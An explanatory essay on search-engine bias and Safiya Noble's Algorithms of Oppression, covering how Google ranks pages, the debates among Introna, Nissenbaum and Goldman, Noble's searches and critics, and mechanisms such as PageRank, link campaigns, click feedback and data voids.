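# Safiya Noble on search-engine bias and the myth of neutral technology

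## What is search-engine bias, and who raised it before Noble?

Search-engine bias is a systematic tilt for or against some people, sources or views in what a search engine shows or ranks highly. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), brought it to a wide readership in 2018 with *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about what Google returned for searches such as "black girls", and why. By then, scholars of law, philosophy and computing had been arguing about this bias for most of two decades, largely over whether big websites crowded out small ones.

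### From the web to the results page

When somebody searches for "bicycle repair shops", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google has already done most of the work. The web has no central register of pages, so Google runs programs called crawlers, which follow links from known pages to new ones and download the text, images and video they find. Crawlers leave out pages that require a login and pages whose owners have blocked crawling.

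Google next indexes the downloaded pages. Its software analyses each page's text, title and images, and when several pages have nearly the same content, it picks one to represent the group. It also records signals such as the page's language, the country its content is meant for and how usable it is. Google stores this information in its index, a database covering hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. It doesn't guarantee that any page will be included, and even a good bicycle repair shop won't appear in the web results for any query if its page is left out.

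When a query arrives, the ranking system finds matching pages in the index and puts them in order. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, so a searcher in Paris and a searcher in Hong Kong see different shops. In *The Politics of Search*, Granka (2010) grouped the main factors into the words on a page, the links to it, and the behaviour of earlier users, especially their clicks. (PageRank, Google's original link score, gives a link more weight when it comes from a page that itself scores highly.) Engineers choose the factors and their weights, and Google keeps the weights confidential.

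The last step is display. The query "bicycle repair shops" will probably bring up local listings and no pictures, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to bring up pictures. The order of results matters a great deal because few people look far down the list. In a study by the Cornell computer scientist Thorsten Joachims, the top result drew 42% of clicks and the second drew 8%. When the two results swapped places, the new top result drew 34%. A page therefore gets much of its audience from its position in the results, regardless of its merits.

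A search results page shows several kinds of content. The ranking system places the organic results, which nobody has paid for, and Google states that it takes no money for a higher rank. Advertisers pay for the sponsored listings.

Autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search as the user types. Google finds common queries from other people that match the text so far, then adjusts for language, location, current trends and the user's past searches. In an example from Google's blog, someone who types "best star trek" may see "best star trek series" or "best star trek episodes". The company filters out suggestions that its systems identify as hateful or sexually explicit, and its staff remove others by hand.

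Image results depend heavily on words. Google works out what a picture shows by combining computer vision with the caption, the text of the surrounding page and the "alt text", a short description that a site's author writes for people who cannot see the image. So a photograph can turn up for a search term partly because of what somebody wrote next to it.

### What counts as bias

Any ranking puts some page first, so a preference alone is a poor test of bias. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a stricter test in "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), which calls a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people or groups. A lender's program can reject applicants without being biased in this sense if it weighs relevant financial facts consistently, but it is biased if it repeatedly treats near-identical applicants differently for reasons unrelated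 to credit. "Search-engine bias" is a looser term that covers any systematic tilt, fair or unfair, and much of the dispute over search engines is about whether a given tilt is unfair.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also distinguished three places that bias can come from.

*Pre-existing bias* enters software from society. Their example was a program that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981, under which a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children. The program would have kept applying that rule even if Parliament had repealed it. In search, the clearest case is autocomplete. If enough people type an insult after a group's name, autocomplete may suggest it to everyone else unless a filter blocks it.

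*Technical bias* comes from the limits or side effects of the technology. An engine that only counts how often a search word occurs will favour long pages, which have more room to repeat it. Granka explains that engines correct for this by adjusting the count for document length.

*Emergent bias* appears only once a system is in use, when people behave in ways its designers had not planned for. Links were a fair sign of what readers valued until people began adding them to change search rankings. By 2004, so many sites had linked to George W. Bush's official biography with the words "miserable failure" that it was the top result for that phrase on both Google and Yahoo.

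It is hard to tell these sources of bias apart from outside. *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) warns that a lopsided list of results does not prove that the ranking algorithm is biased, because the pages available for ranking may themselves be lopsided, so an investigator has to examine both the results and the available pages.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm means depicting a group in a demeaning or distorted way, and it can occur without anyone losing money or a job. Allocative harm means withholding something of value from people. From 1982 to 1986, a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which followed the pattern of earlier admissions, excluded as many as 60 women and ethnic-minority applicants a year. In search, allocative harm often means that businesses lose customers. In 2017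 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping-comparison service more prominently than rivals such as Foundem.

Outsiders cannot read the ranking code, so they often run an audit, in which they send planned queries to a system and measure how its outputs differ between groups. Researchers now use much the same method on language models, which are programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word and then tune to answer requests.

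### The argument over powerful sites

Four years after her paper with Friedman, Nissenbaum wrote about search engines with Lucas Introna, a scholar of information systems. Their *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted in a 2007 anthology) argued that search engines raise political issues as well as technical ones. Search engines systematically leave out some sites and types of site, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and give prominence to others. Introna and Nissenbaum thought this would tend to disadvantage people with little power or money. Many had hoped the early web would instead give a hearing to people whom newspapers and broadcasters ignored.

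They did not expect competition to fix this, because they doubted that searchers had a real choice between engines and predicted that a market in search would pander to mass tastes. They therefore asked for public oversight, and for engines to disclose how they index and rank. Other critics followed, including Diaz, who asked in *Through the Google Goggles* (2008) whether Google repeated the familiar faults of the mass media. Diaz objected that Google might favour popularity over richness and that its advertisements competed with its "editorial" results.

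Much of this stemmed from fear of a feedback loop in which popular sites rank highly, so more people see them and link to them, which raises their rank further. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues tested the idea in *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2005) and found, against their own intuition, that it was wrong for web traffic as a whole. If users followed links at random, a site's traffic T would rise in proportion to its PageRank R. In the real data, traffic rose more slowly, roughly as T ∼ R^γ with γ below 1. If γ were 0.8, a site with ten times the PageRank would get only about six times the visits. This is probably because people search for particular things, and the page that answers an unusual query often belongs to an obscure site.

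Later work supports the same conclusion. *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (2018) compared how strongly different kinds of platform steer people towards popular sites, and found that email services did so most and search engines least. This is good evidence against the view that search, on the whole, makes the biggest sites bigger. But it concerns total traffic across millions of queries, so it cannot show which results appear at the top for one query about one group of people.

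### Goldman's defence

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote the best-known defence of search engines, *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006). He agreed with the critics that engines are not neutral and that people are mistaken to think they are. He went further than some critics in showing how much human judgment goes into them. People decide what to index, which factors the ranking should use and how heavily each should count. In the version that InformIT published, he wrote that automation gives engines a "veneer of objectivity", and he listed cases in which companies had stepped in by hand. In November 2005, for example, he searched Google for "Jew" and found a notice in the space for sponsored links, headed "Offensive Search Results", in which the company said the results disturbed it too. Google's help pages at the time described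 its results as completely automated.

Goldman disagreed with the critics about what follows from search-engine bias. He argued that an engine that made no editorial choices would soon fill up with spam and fraud, and nobody would use it. Making those choices means favouring some pages over others, so a useful engine has to be biased in this sense. He thought the market would limit the bias, because searchers who get poor results can easily switch to another engine. A regulator would need its own view of what people ought to see, and Goldman saw no reason to think that view would be less biased or produce more relevant results. He also expected personalised results to remove the worst of the problem, because different people would see different pages at the top and no single site would take all the attention.

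In *Chandler on Regulating Search Engine Bias*, Goldman (2007) remarked that almost every other academic who had written about search-engine bias wanted to counteract it, usually through regulation. He had expected the worry to fade as people got used to search engines, but in his 2011 post, *"Revisiting Search Engine Bias" Article Now Online*, he admitted that it had if anything grown. By then Google dominated the industry and was promoting its own services on its results pages. Critics had also adopted the slogan "search neutrality", which the textbook chapter *Web Search* explains as keeping organic results free from any manipulation. Goldman argued that no search engine could fully meet that standard, because somebody has to choose the ranking factors.

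Goldman's market argument has some evidence behind it. He cited a test by the search-marketing writer Gord Hotchkiss in which two groups saw the same results page except for the advertisement at the top. Of those who saw a relevant advertisement, 75% said they would use the engine again for a similar search, compared with 5% of those who saw a less relevant one. People do turn away from an engine when its results are plainly irrelevant, but they are much less able to respond to what it leaves out, and Goldman conceded that searchers may never think about results they do not see. The argument also depends on there being a serious rival to switch to, which looked less likely in 2011 than in 2006. And it covers only the searcher's satisfaction, although a results page that demeans a group may harm many people who never typed the query.

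Neither of the remedies Introna and Nissenbaum proposed came about in the decade after their article. Granka, who was working at Google while studying at Stanford, argued in her retrospective that full disclosure would have been a mistake. She pointed out that textbooks already covered the general principles of ranking, and that publishing the exact weights would help spammers more than readers. Rivals might also copy the best formula, leaving the public with several engines that return the same results. This is a reasonable case against publishing the full formula, but a weaker one against letting outside inspectors examine it in confidence, which would be one form of the public oversight that Introna and Nissenbaum also wanted.

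### Safiya Noble

In most of these disputes, the injured party was a website, such as a small publisher or a rival service. Noble, who came from a different background, was concerned with harm to the people the results describe.

Noble grew up in Fresno, California, and studied sociology at the state university there, with a focus on African American and ethnic studies. She then worked in multicultural marketing, advertising and public relations for more than a decade before she began to study the business of selling attention. She earned a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in library and information science, the discipline that trains librarians and studies how people classify and find information. Her 2012 thesis was *Searching for Black Girls: Old Traditions in New Media*.

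Noble taught at Illinois, moved to UCLA in 2014, and was a visiting professor at the University of Southern California from 2017 to 2019. New York University Press published her book *Algorithms of Oppression* in 2018, and she won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2021. She now holds the David O. Sears Presidential Endowed Chair of Social Sciences at UCLA, where she is a professor of gender studies, African American studies and information studies and directs the Center on Race & Digital Justice.

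## What did Noble find, and what does she conclude from it?

Noble found that for some years a Google search for "black girls" returned a page of pornography, and that other searches about women and Black people returned insults and stereotypes. She concluded that a search business run for profit routinely produces such results, and that these results renew old forms of racism and sexism. Her evidence is a close reading of a small set of results pages, not a quantitative analysis.

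### The searches

Noble first googled "black girls" after André Brock, a friend at the University of Michigan, told her in 2009 that she should see what happened. In *A Society, Searching* (2018), the first chapter of her book, she writes that the results stunned her, but that she thought they were an aberration that might pass.

She tried again one spring morning in 2011. Her stepdaughter and some cousins, all close to their teens, were staying with her for the weekend, and she wanted to find something online that would interest them. She checked the results before letting the girls see the screen, and again found a page of pornography. Noble was a doctoral student at the time and used that computer for her research, so she had expected her history of Black feminist reading to affect what Google showed her, but it made no difference. She closed the laptop and suggested other things to do,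 such as seeing a film.

Accounts differ on the dates of these events. Howard (2018), in *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal*, dates the search with the children to 2010, and Noble gives the fall of 2010 elsewhere in the book. The dates here come from her first chapter, which has the fullest account.

On 18 September 2011, Noble saved the first page of search results for "black girls", a query with no sexual terms. In an excerpt from her book published in Time magazine, she lists words from that page, including "pussy" four times, "sugary" twice, and "teen", "porn star" and "hard-core" once each.

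Noble also described running the search with her students in *What Search Engines Say About Women* (2012), an article for the feminist magazine *Bitch*. She asked a class to imagine a girl of eight or sixteen typing "black girls" to find herself and her friends, and a volunteer then ran the search. The top result was a pornographic site one year and a different one the next. The students suspected a mistake, so they put the words in quotation marks and checked that nobody was logged in to Gmail, but they could not explain the results.

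In the article's other searches, "Latinas" and "Asian women" led mainly to pornography, dating and fetishes, and "women athletes" led to lists of the sexiest ones. Noble also searched for "women's magazines" and gave up by page 11 of the results without finding the magazine *Bitch*. This complaint is closer to the older one about small publishers, because a magazine's low ranking doesn't demean anyone.

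For the book she added autocomplete and image searches. On 25 January 2013 she saved Google's suggestions for "why are black women so" and, for comparison, "why are white women so". The book's cover prints a list for the first phrase, which includes "angry", "loud", "mean" and "lazy" but also "attractive" and "confident".

Noble searched Google Images for "ugly" on 5 January 2013 and for "beautiful" on 4 December 2014, without adding "women" to either search. On 15 September 2015 she searched for "professor style" while logged in to her own account. Noble, a professor herself, remarked that the results left out people who look like her, which reflected poorly on Google's personalisation.

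Some of her cases came from other people. In June 2016 Kabir Ali, a Black teenager in Virginia, posted a video of two image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned police mug shots, while "three white teenagers" returned wholesome pictures. Noble commented on the case for *USA Today* and later used it in the book.

### The argument

Noble does not set her argument out in steps, but it has roughly this form:

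1. Google returned pornography for "black girls" although the searcher had typed no sexual word.
2. People take a high rank as a sign that a result is true or important.
3. Google ranks pages in ways that serve its own commercial interests and those of its advertisers.
4. The top results therefore renew stereotypes of Black women that are much older than the web, and lend them fresh authority.
5. Black women and girls cannot change these results, because they are a minority of users and Google controls the ranking.

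Noble concludes that commercial search continually harms Black women and girls as part of its normal operation, so the public should not leave search to companies alone.

Noble uses the absence of a sexual word in the query to answer the obvious defence that Google merely returns what most people want. If that fully explained the results, she argues, one would expect to have to type "porn" to get it. This does not follow, because a ranking system that learns from clicks can put pornography first for "black girls" if most people who type those words are looking for it. Noble's better answer is that popularity would not excuse the result. A girl searching for herself would then see whatever a larger number of men had wanted from the same two words.

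Noble cites surveys by the Pew Research Center as evidence that people trust search engines. In 2012, 73% of American search users told Pew that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy. This is good evidence that people trust search in general, but weaker evidence that anyone who sees a pornographic site at the top of the results takes it for a true account of Black girls, which Pew did not ask about. Noble's claim is partly the subtler one that a high ranking makes such a portrayal look normal.

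Noble calls Google's economic interest the core of her argument. The search results she saved support this step least, because a list of results does not show why each page ranks where it does.

Noble bases her claim about stereotypes on history. She names three figures from American popular culture: the sexually available Jezebel, the angry Sapphire, and Mammy, the devoted servant. The pornography closely matches Jezebel, and suggestions such as "angry" and "loud" match Sapphire. Her evidence here is strong because the resemblance is visible on the page, regardless of how Google produced it.

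Noble's own example shows that Black women can sometimes change the results, so the claim that they cannot is too strong. In the *Bitch* article, she reported that Black Girls Rock!, a charity for young women of colour, had reached a high place on the first page that semester. The charity was promoting a television special at the time, and Noble thought the publicity had sent many people to its site. She pointed out that few organisations can get that kind of help. A group may therefore need a national campaign to improve its results.

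In October 2013 the United Nations launched an advertising campaign that placed real Google search suggestions over the mouths of women of colour. The suggestions for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign's makers treated the suggestions as evidence of what people think about women. Noble agreed that they were disturbing but objected that the campaign blamed the people who search but not the search engine.

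### Algorithmic oppression and technological redlining

Noble calls this pattern algorithmic oppression, meaning that automated systems reproduce racism and sexism as part of their normal operation. She rejects companies' usual description of each embarrassing result as a glitch, because new cases keep appearing after the old ones have gone. Her examples include Google photo software that labelled Black people as apes in 2015, and Google Maps searches for a racist phrase that led users to the White House while Barack Obama lived there.

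A run of such cases suggests that Google was fixing them one at a time without removing the cause. But Noble's claim that the problem is "fundamental to the operating system of the web" would need evidence of how common such cases are compared with the enormous number of searches that cause no trouble, and the cases alone don't provide it. She has also used the term for much more than search. In an interview with the journalist Asher-Schapiro, she applied it to software in large platforms and household brands that people use to "disenfranchise, marginalize, and misrepresent".

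Her second term, technological redlining, is named after redlining, the American practice of denying people loans or insurance, or charging them more, because of their race or neighbourhood. Noble argues that automated decisions now discriminate in similar ways, out of sight. The comparison fits allocative harm, such as being denied a loan, better than it fits the "black girls" results, where the harm is representational.

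The book's clearest case of lost money involves Yelp, a website where customers find and review local businesses. Noble interviewed a woman she calls Kandis, who runs a salon for Black hair in a prestigious college town. Kandis had relied on word of mouth, and she became harder to find as customers moved to Yelp. She felt she could not become visible there without buying advertising she could not afford. The university's retreat from affirmative action had also hurt her business. One owner's account cannot separate those two causes or show that Yelp treats Black-owned salons worse than other small businesses that do not advertise. It does show how a ranking could deprive someone of their income, which none of the Google pages do.

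Noble also places search engines in a longer history of classification, which she knew from her training in library science. Libraries give each book standard subject headings so readers can find everything on a topic, and most American libraries take theirs from the Library of Congress. Noble cites scholars who have shown that these headings, and the Dewey Decimal System for shelving books, misdescribed women, Black people, Asian Americans, Jews and Roma, and treated them as departures from a norm. One of her examples is a two-year effort to replace the heading "illegal aliens". Jackson, writing for librarians in *Book Review*, found the parallel persuasive and linked the book to a decades-old campaign by critical librarians against headings that demean or erase people.

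The Library of Congress precedent supports Noble's view that sorting information involves judgments about people, even when the result looks like a plain technical list. But it raises a doubt about her emphasis on profit, because the Library sells no advertising and its headings still demeaned people. Commercial motives are therefore not necessary for this kind of harm, and taking search out of private hands would not be enough to prevent it. Search rankings are also harder to challenge than headings, because critics can object to a phrase somebody chose and ask for another, while a ranking depends on hundreds of factors and may change before a complaint is settled.

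### Close reading instead of counting

Noble closely reads search results from a Black feminist standpoint. She types a short query that an ordinary person might use and saves the first page. She then examines what the organic results and advertisements state and imply about Black women, and compares this with how American media have portrayed them. For "black girls" she also opens the top organic result and the first advertisement. In an earlier article, *Google Search* (2013), she frames the underlying question as what values classification assigns to race and gender.

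The Black feminist part of Noble's approach determines what she looks for. Following the philosopher Sandra Harding, she holds that the questions researchers fail to ask shape our picture of society as much as the answers they find. Research on race has often treated Black men as the typical case, and research on gender, white women. Someone who searched for "women" and then "black people" could therefore miss what comes up for "black girls". The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named the study of such overlaps intersectionality, and a review in American Scientist singled out Noble's use of it for praise.

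Noble preferred close reading to a count because, she writes, it takes in the conditions behind the results and so offers "more than numbers". She argues that a demeaning link matters more when it is about a marginalised group, since powerful people can shrug off a bad portrayal, while others are more likely to judge members of a marginalised group by the group's reputation. A count would treat the two kinds of link as equal. She also wanted to start a public debate, and described her cases as "only a handful of illustrative searches".

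Noble also rejects the idea that critics must first understand the code, since people who cannot build a television set can still object to a racist programme. That seems right for judging whether a results page demeans somebody. It is less helpful for explaining who or what produced the page, which Noble wants to do as well.

The saved page from September 2011 proves that Google put pornography first at least once for a plain query about Black girls. The searches by Noble and her students in different years make it very unlikely that this was a one-off. But the saved pages don't show how many people saw such results, or how much worse "black girls" fared than "white girls" under the same conditions. An audit can make that comparison if it runs the queries for each group from the same place and at the same time.

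In the excerpt in Time, Noble includes white girls in a list of those whose identities she found commercialised, sexualised or made into curiosities in 2013. Some of the bias in her original search results may therefore have come from the word "girls", which pornographic sites use for adult women of every race. This would probably not surprise her, since her subject is sexism as well as racism, but separating the effects of the two would require quantitative data.

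### What reviewers objected to

Noble's work is easiest to attack for its small number of searches. In his review, *Safiya Umoja Noble, Algorithms of Oppression* (2019), the communication scholar Christian considered whether her original result was a fluke. He thought Noble had answered that worry by also searching for white, Asian, Latina and American Indian girls, because all of these searches returned misogynistic, racist or otherwise unhelpful results. He called her method autoethnography, in which a researcher uses her own experience as evidence about a culture, and judged that it established her claim that the problem was systemic. That judgment goes too far because, although more searches make a fluke less likely, Noble picked the queries, and an investigator who looks for bad results will tend to report the queries that produce them. Christian also acknowledged that the book sometimes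 raises more questions than it can handle.

Another difficulty is that Google's results keep changing. By the time the book appeared, its central example was out of date. Noble noted on 15 April 2012, on her page for the *Bitch* article *Missed Connections*, that pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", although the book dates the change to August 2012. She acknowledges the change, presents the first chapter as history, and says she kept searching at least once a month. When she lectures, audience members check the results on their phones, and they are much more horrified on some days than on others.

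She replies that the particular results matter less than the process that keeps producing new ones. That is a fair point, and a critic cannot refute a claim about 2011 with a search from 2018. But a claim about a continuing process needs evidence collected over time. A complete log of her monthly searches, with places and settings, would be stronger evidence than selected screenshots because it would include the days when she found nothing objectionable.

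The geographer Ryan Burns, who shares Noble's politics, made the most searching criticism. In a *Book Review Symposium* (2019), he complained that readers never see an algorithm, only screenshots of results. He noted that Google often tests several versions of its software at once and joins many components together, so it is hard to tell which part is responsible for what. He credited Noble with distinguishing ordinary results from advertisements and from the tricks of search engine optimisation, but thought that she later treated them all as "the algorithm".

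Burns is right about this, and it matters because the remedy depends on whether pornographers pushed their sites up by manipulating links or Google chose to favour them. Noble partly sidesteps the issue by saying that she does not look deeply at what Google or its advertisers intend, and concentrates on the conditions in which Black women live. This does not weaken her case about harm, but it makes it harder to argue that the company's motives caused it.

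He also asked how much of what Noble saw came from Google's data about her rather than from its ranking system. She has a good reply. In 2012 she had stressed that location, browsing history and pornography filters all affect results, and had wondered whether teaching in the Midwest made hers worse. In the book she adds that results are "generally quite similar" from one user to another. Her own experience supports this, since neither her research history nor her students' precautions got rid of the pornography. But those checks don't rule out an effect of location.

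Burns objected to Noble's reasoning, but he reached nearly the same conclusion, that search should be a public resource under democratic control.

### The IEEE episode

The best-known attack on *Algorithms of Oppression* came from someone who had not read it. In early February 2018, a couple of weeks before publication, Noble tweeted a link to the book's Amazon page. In the description, the publisher invited readers to search for "black girls" and told them that "Big Booty" and other sexually explicit terms were likely to come up. The publisher added that the results for "white girls" were "radically different".

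Alexander Magoun, a historian at the History Center of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers, ran the searches himself. According to Ferguson's column *In Search of Black and White*, which takes Magoun's side, the first page for "black girls" had no pornography. It showed the coding school Black Girls Code, Black Girls Rock!, a dance video, a video of a fight, and articles from The Root and the Guardian. Every result for "white girls" concerned a 2016 film called *White Girl*. Magoun said from the center's official account that the searches did not quite match Noble's thesis.

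Noble answered that she had written the book over several years, that search results change, and that her thesis did not depend on comparing two of them. She asked Magoun whether he had read the book, and he said he was responding to its description on Amazon. Other scholars were angry, and Flaherty (2018) reported in Inside Higher Ed that some called his comments dismissive, inappropriate or racist.

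Ferguson thought Magoun had only casually checked a claim in an advertisement. The description was in the present tense and failed when Magoun tested it, so he was right on that narrow point. But he presented the result as a problem for Noble's thesis, not having read the book, where Noble reports that pornography had lost its place at the top of the "black girls" results six years earlier.

The next day Magoun apologised on behalf of himself and the IEEE for his remarks about a book "which I have not read", and Noble accepted. The History Center then deleted the apology, according to a news report quoted by Digital Humanities Now in *Sexism, Twitter, and 'Algorithms of Oppression' (Round-Up)* (2018).

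## How does a search engine come to rank degrading pages first?

A search engine can rank degrading pages first without anyone at the company wanting them there. Its ranking depends on which pages exist, who links to them, what earlier users clicked and which words people use for a group, and any of these can favour pornographers or propagandists. Outsiders can work out how each factor would produce results like Google's for "black girls" in 2011, and what Google could have done about them, but they cannot tell how much each one contributed.

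### Links and PageRank

Boldi, Vigna and Santini, in *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, explain Google's link score with an imaginary surfer who wanders about the web. At each step the surfer usually clicks a random link on the current page, but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run. As a formula:

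R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(q)/L(q)

R(p) is the score of page p and N is the number of pages. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q, so each page splits its influence equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the probability that the surfer clicks a link instead of jumping.

In a web of five pages, A, B and C are pornographic sites that all link to one another. D and E are blogs by Black women that link to each other, and E also links to A, perhaps to complain about it. Every page starts with a score of 0.2. In the first round, A receives half of B's score, half of C's and half of E's, which makes 0.3. Multiplying by 0.85 and adding the 0.03 that every page gets from random jumps gives A a score of 0.285. D receives only half of E's score, so the same calculation lowers its score to 0.115. The calculation repeats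 until the scores stop changing. The table shows the final scores, along with two variations.

| Page | Links as described | Without E's link to A | With an added link from A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.299 | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| B | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| C | 0.273 | 0.200 | 0.192 |
| D | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| E | 0.087 | 0.200 | 0.213 |

With the links as described, the pornographic ring holds about 85% of the total score, although the formula has no term for race, sex or money. The ring scores so high because it receives a link from outside and sends none back, so the surfer can follow a link in but can leave only by a random jump. Tight linking alone is not enough, since all five pages would score the same without E's link to A. If A linked back to E, E would score higher than B and C.

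PageRank counts a link as a vote for a page even when the person linking to it is complaining about it. Noble makes this point about academic citations, the model for PageRank, because a bibliography does not show whether the author accepted or rejected the works in it. She adds that a scholar's article normally passes peer review before anyone cites it, while people can link to a web page that no one has reviewed.

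*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) calls a page's importance "inherently subjective" but proposes a method for rating pages "objectively and mechanically" by the attention people give them. The calculation is mechanical, but people also give attention to pages they don't approve of, and someone who owns many websites can direct a lot of attention to himself.

PageRank alone cannot bring up pornography for "black girls", because its formula doesn't include the query. PageRank helps to order pages that already match the words. Noble's saved page also doesn't show which pages linked to which, so a ring of this kind is a possible but unproven explanation of her results.

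### Link campaigns

Once links raised a page's rank, people began making them for that purpose. This is part of search engine optimisation (SEO), which also includes rewriting a page's text and code to suit chosen queries.

The PageRank formula shows why link campaigns work. A page with no incoming links still gets a minimum score of (1 − d)/N from random jumps. If somebody sets up 100 such pages, each with a single link to the same site, each page passes 85% of its score to that site. The site ends up with 86 times the minimum score without a link from anyone else. Google treats this as spam and tries to catch it, so real campaigns have to be subtler.

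The words of a link also matter, because search engines use them as a description of the linked page. People relied on this to push George W. Bush's biography to the top of the results for "miserable failure," a practice known as Google bombing. According to internet lore, Noble writes, the term comes from Adam Mathes, who in 2001 attached the words "talentless hack" to a friend's website. A pornographer can use the same method to raise his site in the results for "black girls" by getting enough other sites to link to it with those words.

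Search engine optimisation (SEO) tends to favour the sites that earn most from a visit. A pornographic site can turn visitors into subscribers and spend some of the income on SEO consultants, while a youth club gains little money from ranking first. The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?* describes a cottage industry of such consultants outside Google, and Noble calls SEO a multibillion-dollar business.

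Noble also writes that Google is "in the business of selling optimization", which blurs the line between two businesses. Google sells advertisements beside the organic results, while SEO firms try to change how sites rank within those results, often against Google's wishes, as she acknowledges elsewhere in the chapter. If optimisation put pornography first in 2011, then the pornographers were responsible for the ranking and Google was responsible for failing to stop them. That is a serious charge, but it differs from the charge that Google ranked the sites highly to make money.

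### "Girls" as a trade term

Pornographers sort their products by race and call the adult women in them girls, so "black girls" and "Asian girls" are product categories for them. They put these phrases in titles, tags and web addresses because customers search for them. Parents, teachers and charities also write about Black girls, but they have less reason to repeat the exact phrase. A school club's page might refer to "our students" or "young women of colour". A search engine that relies heavily on matching words will therefore find "black girls" more often, and in more prominent places, on pornographic pages.

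Some of the evidence comes from the porn industry. Input's *How to fight racism in porn by using SEO* covers panels, hosted by the fetish site Kink.com, at which performers of colour discussed the labels on their work. One of them, Sir Jon Julius, said performers could agree to use empowering tags in place of racist ones, and that anyone who wanted to take over a tag should flood it with their own videos. The plan makes sense only if racial tags bring in customers. The same usage had reached Google's software for advertisers. The Root's *Google's Online Marketing Tool Identified 'Black Girls' Searches With Porn* reported that Keyword Planner, which helps businesses choose search terms to advertise against, connected "Black girls" with pornography.

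Another of the ten results on Noble's 2011 page was for Black Girls, a British band of white men. That result is easiest to explain if Google was matching a phrase and barely accounted for the possibility that the searcher might want to read about people. Different phrases match pages from different publishers, which may be why a search for "three black teenagers" returned mug shots rather than pornography.

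This partly answers Noble's question about why people got porn without typing "porn". The sellers and their customers already understood "black girls" as a sexual term.

Google had the same problem with the word "Jew", which antisemites had appropriated. It posted a notice about those results, encouraging people to search for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. Noble objected that this made searchers responsible for bad results that only Google could control. She is right that Google was better placed to act, because a company can adjust its ranking far more easily than the public can change its vocabulary.

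### Learning from clicks

Search engines also learn from what users do with the results. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes ranking as an estimate of which page is most likely to give a user a "positive interaction". Michael Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and danah boyd is a researcher at Microsoft and the institute Data & Society. They report that fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to the second page of results. Nearly all the clicks an engine learns from are therefore on pages it had already ranked highly.

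Suppose that X and Y are equally good answers to a query, and X starts at the top because it has a few more links. If 400 of every 1,000 searchers click the top result and 100 click the second, an engine that simply counted clicks would score X four times as highly as Y and keep it at the top. X's lead in clicks would grow as searches accumulated. Even if Y were 50% more appealing than X, it would get only 150 clicks per 1,000 searches from second place, still far fewer than X's 400.

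Engineers know about this problem and can correct for it by comparing a page's clicks with the number its position usually brings. X got 400 clicks, which is normal for a top result. The better version of Y got 150 when 100 was normal for its position, so Y should move up.

That correction removes the advantage of early position, but the ranking still favours what most searchers want. If 700 of every 1,000 people who typed "black girls" wanted pornography and 300 wanted something else, pornography would come first even if the engine corrected perfectly for position. Some of the 300 would then add a word such as "books" or "hair", or give up. If 150 of them stopped using the two-word query, the people who wanted pornography would make up 700 of the remaining 850, or 82%, and the next round of click data would be more lopsided. Noble closed her laptop when she saw the results, so she left no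 click in favour of anything better.

Only Google could know the real proportions, and it certainly had the means to learn from them. The American antitrust case against the company later showed how much its ranking relies on users' behaviour. The finding by Fortunato and colleagues about total traffic doesn't contradict this feedback loop, because the loop operates within a single query, where most people see much the same list.

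### Autocomplete

Autocomplete draws on past queries, so its suggestions give some idea of what users want. In early 2018, Bing's suggestions for "subway" included "menu", "coupons" and "nutrition". Golebiewski and boyd concluded from these that more people were looking for the sandwich chain than the train.

Search suggestions are a poor guide to public opinion when only an unusual group begins a query in a certain way. Imagine that a million people search for something about an ethnic group, and 500 of them begin with "why are they so". If 300 of those 500 finish with the same insult, it becomes the top suggestion, although 999,700 people typed nothing of the kind. Golebiewski and boyd make this argument about "Jews are", which very few people type, often with hostile intentions. The same reasoning probably applies to "why are black women so", since people tend to begin that way when they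 already have a complaint in mind. It also weakens the United Nations campaign, because the suggestions it used mainly show what people who start a search with "women should" think.

A suggestion can then reinforce itself, because users who accept it add to its count. It may also lead them to a subject they had not planned to look up. WGBH's *What Happened When Dylann Roof Asked Google for Information About Race* (2017) carries a report by NPR, the American public radio network, which tested Google's suggestions in December 2016 and January 2017. Typing "black on" produced "black on white crime" as the top suggestion. With one more letter, the list also included "black on white violence" and "black on white racism". Typing "white on w" brought up both "white on white crime" and "white on white kitchen".

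Google's filters can let hostile search suggestions through until somebody points them out. In December 2016 the Guardian reported that Google was suggesting "are jews evil", and Google said it acted within hours. When NPR checked a few weeks later, Google suggested "are jews white" and "are jews a race". Noble describes an earlier claim that a French antiracism organisation brought against Google over suggestions that added the word "Jew" to people's names. Google settled the claim in 2012.

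### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few good pages exist, so whoever writes pages to match it fills the results. Golebiewski coined the term in 2018. His and boyd's simplest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas locality of about 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held little except weather and directory sites that generate a page for every town. Almost nobody searched for it. Anyone who built a site with the town's name on it and did a little search-engine optimization could probably have reached the first page, and could then have mentioned the town on talk radio to get people to search for it.

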